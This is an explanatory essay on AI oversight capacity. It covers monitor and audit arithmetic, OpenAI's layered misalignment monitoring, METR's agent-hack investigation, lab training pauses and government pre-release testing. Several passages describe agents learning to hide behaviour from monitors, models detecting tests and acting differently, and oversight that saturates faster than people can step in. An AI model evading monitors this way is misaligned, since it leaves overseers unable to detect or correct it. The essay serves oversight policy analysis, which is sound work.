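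This growth in output has made human code review a bottleneck at Anthropic. An engineer who spent four hours a week reviewing code in 2024 would need 32 hours to review eight times as much code at the same pace. The problem has spread beyond engineering. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now build tools to keep track of the agents instead.

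Anthropic has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Missing Junior Loop", in which companies automate the routine work that used to teach people to judge harder work, and later run short of experienced reviewers. It is too early to know whether this will happen, but the FDA and the patent office both found experienced reviewers slow to replace, even though they had junior staff to train.

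### How AI screening works

A company that can't read all of its agents' work can have an AI monitor read it and pass the suspicious items to people. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions in a day, 1% of them bad. The monitor catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for people to read | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Cleared by the monitor | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
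| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

At five minutes an item, people spend about 49 hours reading instead of 833, but they miss ten bad actions, and about 85% of the items they read are false alarms.

The company can look for the missed actions by auditing a random sample of what the monitor cleared. A 2% audit covers about 188 items and finds very little:

188 × 10 / 9,415 ≈ 0.2 bad actions on average

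The audit finds nothing on about four days in five, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the day's work was free of problems. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, people would have to read about 26% of the cleared items, or roughly 2,400.

Over 100 such days, a 2% audit would find about 20 missed actions and leave about 980 undiscovered. Those 20 are enough for a rough estimate of how often the monitor fails. Random audits can therefore measure a monitor's performance on common faults, but they are a poor way to catch any particular fault.

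Rare, serious faults are much harder to check for. Suppose one agent action in a million is disastrous. At 10,000 actions a day, that is about one disaster every 100 days, and the monitor raises around 50,000 false alarms in the same period. If the monitor flags the disastrous action, a tired reviewer may dismiss it along with the false alarms. If the monitor misses it, the audit has a 2% chance of catching it. The company could run this system for years without learning whether its monitor catches 90% of such actions or 30%.

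A company can learn more by planting examples of faults and counting how many the monitor flags, although this tests only the faults someone has imagined. For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending confidential files outside the company, it is safer to require approval first or withhold the access the agent would need. In the example, one day's alarms would take six people a full day to review, so an agent could finish such an action long before anyone read the warning. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways systems of many agents can fail.

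### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a more elaborate version of this arrangement, with four automated layers followed by a human response. The first consists of activation probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it runs. Probes generally add little computation because the model has to produce those numbers anyway. The second is an AI model that reviews the agents' behaviour, the third is an agent that investigates, and the fourth is a further automated investigation. The aim is for people to step in before an incident gets worse. The system now covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

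Extra layers of review save people time, but they can also discard real problems. Suppose a second AI checks the 585 flagged items in the earlier example, keeps 95% of the bad ones and throws out 80% of the false alarms. People then read about 185 items instead of 585, but the number of bad actions that get through rises from 10 to between 14 and 15. A later layer that receives only flagged items cannot recover what the first one missed. The first layer should therefore be very sensitive, even if it raises many false alarms, and later layers can be more selective.

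OpenAI tests the system that monitors its internal agents on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. It needs several methods because recorded incidents include only those somebody noticed, and ordinary traffic rarely contains a serious one. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an outside test of the system as it stood in July, found gaps in its coverage.

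It is also difficult to decide what to do with the alarms. If a company trains its agents until they stop setting off alarms, the agents can learn either to behave better or to hide their behaviour better, and the alarm count falls in both cases. OpenAI says it tries to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade detection. A company that wants to keep its monitor informative has to give up some of the training it could do with the results.

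Even after an incident comes to light, there may be too much evidence for people to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, into a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the transcripts averaged one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 31 working years to read them all. METR instead used AI to read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and was unsure whether it could trust the answers.

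METR also had to ask OpenAI several times to raise its usage limit, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. OpenAI agreed, but the investigators were relying on the company they were investigating for the capacity to do the work. Regulators funded by user fees have a similar dependence on the companies they oversee. A company could use this dependence to slow an inquiry without refusing anything outright.

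### Can AI help people judge better?

An AI reviewer can point out possible faults and leave the decision to a person. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise AI-written code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also invented problems. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

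Debate is a more ambitious method. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two AI debaters argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. This result is encouraging for overseers who know less than the systems they oversee. But one of the two answers was always correct, while in real research both may be wrong, and there may be no text that settles the matter. Both experiments also used models much weaker than today's. Stronger models could be more useful as critics, or their misleading arguments could be harder to see through.

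At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every code change before engineers can merge it. The company ran it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so each catch would have been a gain. Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate with this figure, so it is hard to know how much time the tool saves its engineers.

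AI judges may also favour AI work, because language models tend to rate their own output too highly. If a company let a model choose between its own draft and an employee's, the model could sometimes pick the worse one, and the company's records would still show that a reviewer had compared them.

Some of Anthropic's own figures rely on Claude as a judge. The company reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, but a Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes. Claude also judged whether a model or a researcher had suggested the better next step. It usually preferred the researcher's suggestion when the researcher had chosen well, which partly eases the worry about bias in that comparison, but a smaller bias could still have raised the 64% figure. A better check would be to have people grade a random sample of the same cases without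 knowing who produced what.

Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Similar models may make the same errors, and each reviewer may also leave problems to the others, as people in groups tend to do (diffusion of responsibility). If a company tells an agent that a monitor will read its work, and tells the monitor that people will read its flags, each may leave the difficult judgment to the next layer. Diffusion of responsibility among AI reviewers is a guess, but a company could easily test for it by changing what it tells each layer about the others.

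### Decisions to slow down

When reviewers can't keep up, a company can also hold back the work. OpenAI paused training of Astra, then an unreleased model, for two weeks and put a larger training run for a future model on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing down because its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they behaved in ways their developers didn't intend.

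The pause shows that a company under heavy commercial pressure will sometimes interrupt its own work over safety concerns. It doesn't show how often the company continues when it should stop, and outsiders can't easily judge that. Pausing during training also has an advantage over waiting until release, because a company can use a model internally before selling it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company treats internal use as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and close monitoring, and confines models to sealed-off test environments during research. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

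Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay in an essay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

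As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for models with significantly greater capabilities. This is meant to stop AI systems from building their successors faster than people can understand them. Unlike the FDA's review clock, which sets a target for when reviewers should finish, a waiting period guarantees reviewers a minimum amount of time before anyone relies on the model. That gives them less reason to rush, but it doesn't ensure that they use the time well.

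### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of these measures (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). In its model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply again to each new model.

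| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule applies to every small improvement in a model. The comparison is probably more reliable than the individual numbers. A single delay postpones one training run, while a recurring wait slows the whole cycle in which each model helps build the next. Naito makes a similar argument about submissions, that slowing the growth of the load helps more than a single increase in capacity.

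Anthropic's stated aim for the training delay was to have better safeguards in place before training one particular model. The two-to-three-day estimate measures only how much time the world gains before dangerous AI arrives. If the company uses the six weeks to close a security hole, the benefit could be large even if the delay barely changes the forecast, but outsiders can't yet tell whether it has done so.

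Lifland and his colleagues think a much longer stop is needed. They expect that learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by American companies alone would probably not be enough. They want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal for both countries to slow down. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would want American research to resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

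Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that it has great benefits and can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long the safety work will take. Amodei's plan could work within the American lead if a year or two of careful pacing is enough, but no company can wait alone if the work takes a decade.

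Anthropic had already said in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It noted that one company can pause at once, but that this mainly changes which company leads. Verification is the difficult part, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. An agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

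A pause would relieve the reviewers only if it stopped new work from arriving. In the earlier example of a body that receives 180 cases a month and can decide 100, a six-week stop in new cases would let it clear 150. Once work resumed, the backlog would grow by 80 a month and return to its previous size in less than two months. Anthropic's agents keep producing code and experiments during the training delay, so its reviewers get less relief than that unless the company uses the time to improve how it checks the agents' work.

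## Government testing of AI models before release

In most countries, the company that builds an AI model decides whether it is safe enough to release. Since 2023, governments have set up institutes to test the most capable models, known as frontier models, before release. These institutes receive far fewer cases than the FDA or the patent office, but their tests can go out of date within months. The British and American institutes also have no legal power to stop a release.

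### Who does the testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science department, lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, without specifying over how many years. Companies let the institute test unreleased models voluntarily. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the gaps in British law include the lack of a legal right to access models and of a power to stop them.

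The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST now also uses a new name for it, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It has voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and Anthropic and OpenAI have shared models with it since 2024. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding at about $15 million this year, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The think tank IFP considers this too little for the centre's duties.

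The European Union has more legal power. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the 2024 AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, order changes, restrict or recall it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But developers don't need the office's approval to release a model.

| Body | Staff | Yearly funding | Access to unreleased models | Power to stop a model |
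|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | more than 100 technical staff | £66 million | voluntary | none |
| CAISI (US) | less than a third of AISI's | about $15 million | voluntary | none |
| AI Office (EU) | more than 125 in 2025, many on other work | part of the Commission's budget | can demand access | can restrict or recall |

CAISI also has less influence than its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for three recent models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, so the comparison is rough. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days.

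### The American arrangement

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which they choose together with the government. The public may get the model later than these partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

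Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic took both models offline until 1 July. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the apparent trigger was Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards, not a formal test or an agreed threshold. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its results had little influence on the decision.

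On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given a broad launch the "green light". In July, CNBC reported in a story reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was also deciding who could use new models early. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases.

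Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that these steps together amount to licensing. The government sets the standard, chooses the early users and influences the release date. Companies could refuse to cooperate, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

Conner is probably right about the effect, although two cases aren't enough to show what the government would do if a company refused. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit system without a basis in law. But such a ruling would help only a company willing to sue, and the government acted against Anthropic under existing export control laws. In some ways, this informal system is harder on companies than formal licensing, because a drug company can read the FDA's standards in advance,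 knows the target date for a decision, and gets a list of faults if its application fails.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order contains the basis of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. The James Madison Institute, which opposes licensing, prefers voluntary testing by CAISI and warns that officials will use any power to block a model as a political weapon. Its warning is reasonable, particularly since the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. But officials forced the models offline without a licensing law, so avoiding one doesn't remove the danger. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal could reduce it.

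### What the government hasn't disclosed

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would be a serious problem for AISI, which depends on early access to American models.

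Transformer reports that in June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the issue with White House officials that month.

The government has good reason to keep its exact hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. But it could safely publish how many models it tests, how long testing takes and how often it asks for a delay. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a model was reviewed thoroughly.

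### How many models are under test

Suppose four developers each release 13 models a year, and each model spends 30 days with the testers. By Little's law, the average number under test is

52 × 30 / 365 ≈ 4.3

A leaked earlier draft of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days, which would have tripled this to about 13.

Developers release main product generations less often than thirteen times a year. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in late June and launched GPT-6.2 in mid-November, with GPT-6 in between, which is a new generation about every ten weeks, or five a year. If all four developers kept that pace, they would release 20 models a year, and only 1.6 would be under test at a time. Smaller versions and updates could bring the yearly total much closer to 52.

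With 4.3 models under test, AISI would have about 23 technical staff per model if they did nothing else. CAISI might have about seven, assuming its technical staff is just under a third the size of AISI's. At 52 releases a year, CAISI's budget would come to about $290,000 per release.

These staffing figures suggest that 30 days could be enough to run a good set of existing tests, but they leave out the time needed to build new ones.

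### What one test takes

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for measuring AI models' hacking ability. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had no deliberate weak point for models to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. A model starts with a connection to the network but no company login, and has to gain control of the research systems (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

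GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If a model's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so even 12 runs are strong evidence of ability.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
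| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. At the median cost per run, the 12 runs would come to about $2,000. The test was therefore quick and cheap to run, although it took months to build. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer."

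The result probably exaggerates the danger to a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's Windows protections, and nobody was watching for intruders. A router error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. However, a larger budget or a skilled human partner could make the models more dangerous than they were in the test. AISI had warned in July that low-budget tests can understate what models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

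AISI's hacking tests have become obsolete quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that a model first completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. If each new generation beats the hardest existing test, and one developer's generations arrive every 72 days, a five-month building time means that the institute always needs about two new tests under construction:

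150 / 72 ≈ 2.1

That is for hacking alone. Biological weapons, deception and other risks need their own tests.

Testers can save some time with a tool AISI has released that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough. For example, measuring a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 attempts, but a rate near 95% takes only about 18. The tool doesn't speed up the design of tests, which is slower work than running them.

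### What a result means

Unlike a drug trial, which measures what happens to patients, Zero Energy measures what a model can do in one artificial setting. The harm after release also depends on the model's safeguards, the people who use it and how well their targets defend themselves. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do.

No one has agreed on which test result should block a release. OpenAI itself rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, then launched it with safeguards days after AISI finished testing. Two weeks after the launch, AISI published its findings, which it said supported the rating. The launch may have been reasonable if the safeguards work well, but a test with the safeguards off can't show whether they do. A regulator would need to test both the model's full abilities and how easily users can get around its safeguards.

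### Would the FDA's remedies work?

Several politicians and researchers want something closer to an FDA for AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a single British AI regulator with enforcement powers. Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with public disclosure and court review. Such a regulator could use the FDA's methods to manage its workload, though some of them suit AI much better than others.

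A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI. Four large developers could cover that with fees of $25 million each, a small sum next to the cost of a frontier model. Fees are also attractive because Congress has been slow to pay. A House budget rule limited another bill to $20 million.

Only four companies would pay these fees, so if one withheld its payment, the regulator would lose a quarter of its fee income. The FDA's experience suggests that fees influence an agency's priorities more than its individual decisions, and that influence would be stronger with only four payers. Congress should therefore set the amount itself, base it on company size rather than the number of tests, and keep developers out of negotiations over what the regulator tests.

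Payment in computing or model access carries the same risk. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to detect biological threats rather than approve models, but a regulator funded this way would depend heavily on companies it might need to restrict.

A ten-month review like the FDA's would last longer than the time between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2, so an AI regulator needs a much shorter deadline. Thirty days may be enough if the tests already exist and the model arrives in nearly final form. The review period should start only when testers have everything they need, including a version of the model without safeguards. The regulator also needs the power to extend the review when it finds a serious problem. Otherwise the model is released by default when time runs short, much as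 patents are granted when examiners run short of time.

**Tiers by risk.** Testers could spend most of their time on new generations and check updates quickly. If 12 of the 52 releases took 30 days and the other 40 took five, the average number under test would fall to

(12 × 30 + 40 × 5) / 365 ≈ 1.5

It is hard to know which updates are minor. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Tech Policy Press notes that such a threshold is only a first screen, because inexpensive training afterwards can greatly change what a model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took, though its version number suggests only an update. A regulator could rerun its old tests on every update, which costs little once the tests are built, and order a full review if the results jump.

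In a **staged release**, a developer gives a model to selected partners first, then to the public, while testing continues. Like the FDA's accelerated approval, this depends on later checks and a working way to withdraw the product. Anthropic's models, which ran on servers the company could control, went offline almost immediately in June, whereas the FDA took four years to remove the drug Makena. A staged release should also require the developer to report serious incidents and to keep giving testers access so they can run new tests on old models.

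Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that developers of open models lose control once they publish the weights, so staged release doesn't work for these models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework leaves open models out. The framework therefore covers only the models a government can recall.

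Testers could reasonably ask for more evidence before an open release, for example several months of use on the developer's own servers without a serious incident. This would delay researchers and small companies that rely on open models. It also wouldn't bind developers in other countries, and some of the strongest open models are Chinese.

### Letting others do the review

A government that can't hire enough testers might let private organisations do some of the work. The FDA has done this with medical devices since the late 1990s. The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can pay an accredited outside reviewer, who examines the file and sends the FDA a recommendation. The agency then makes the final decision, normally within 30 days.

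The FDA saves time only when it trusts the outside review, and inconsistent reviews have limited the savings so far. If outside reviewers handled 20% of applications and the FDA repeated half of the work on each, its workload would fall by only 10%.

Aviation regulators delegate much more. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of a design on its behalf, and it relied heavily on Boeing employees to certify the 737 MAX. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA engineers didn't know about the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

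A congressional investigation later published a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did certification work for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they perceived potential undue pressure. Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes, since airline safety had improved greatly over decades of delegation. The more specific failure was that Boeing changed a critical system and the FAA's own experts didn't reassess it. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over which employees could act for it.

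When AI companies test their own models, they have the same conflict of interest as Boeing in its certification work. Models also change up to the day of release, so testers can easily approve one version while the public gets another. AISI, for example, tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. At a minimum, a developer should have to report every change made after testing and let the government repeat the important tests on the final version.

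### Licensed private verifiers

Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire one but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. The bill had not been formally introduced when Transformer described it. The idea resembles "regulatory markets", a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, the government sets the goals, and private regulators compete to find the best ways of meeting them.

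Supporters argue that private verifiers could afford specialists the government can't and develop new tests faster, and that officials would have to supervise only a few verifiers instead of examining every model. The proposal addresses a real shortage of specialists, since CAISI's whole budget would pay for only a small number of them at the salaries AI companies offer.

The main objection to private verifiers is that each developer would choose and pay its own. A strict verifier would lose customers to a lenient one, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could take their mortgage securities to whichever agency would give the best rating. Private verifiers would also recruit from the same small group of experts as AISI and CAISI, so some of the new capacity would be taken from the government.

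A 2025 California bill proposed some protection from lawsuits for developers certified by a private body. This would encourage companies to take part, but critics also worry that it could leave injured people without compensation when a verifier makes a mistake.

Verifiers might be less lenient if developers paid for reviews through a common fund and the government assigned verifiers at random. CAISI could also repeat the tests on some models and withdraw the licences of verifiers that missed serious faults. If it repeated 10 of 52 reviews and each took 30 days, it would have fewer than one model under test at a time on average, which even a small institute could manage. But it would have only about a 19% chance of catching a particular bad approval, so the government should review the riskiest models every time.

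Zero Energy is an example of a safer kind of delegation. SpecterOps supplied expertise for building the test, while AISI ran it and judged the results. Building tests takes far longer than running them, so governments could add a lot of capacity by paying private firms to build more tests while still making the final judgment themselves. They would need to keep the tests away from AI developers and avoid hiring firms that also work for the developers under review.
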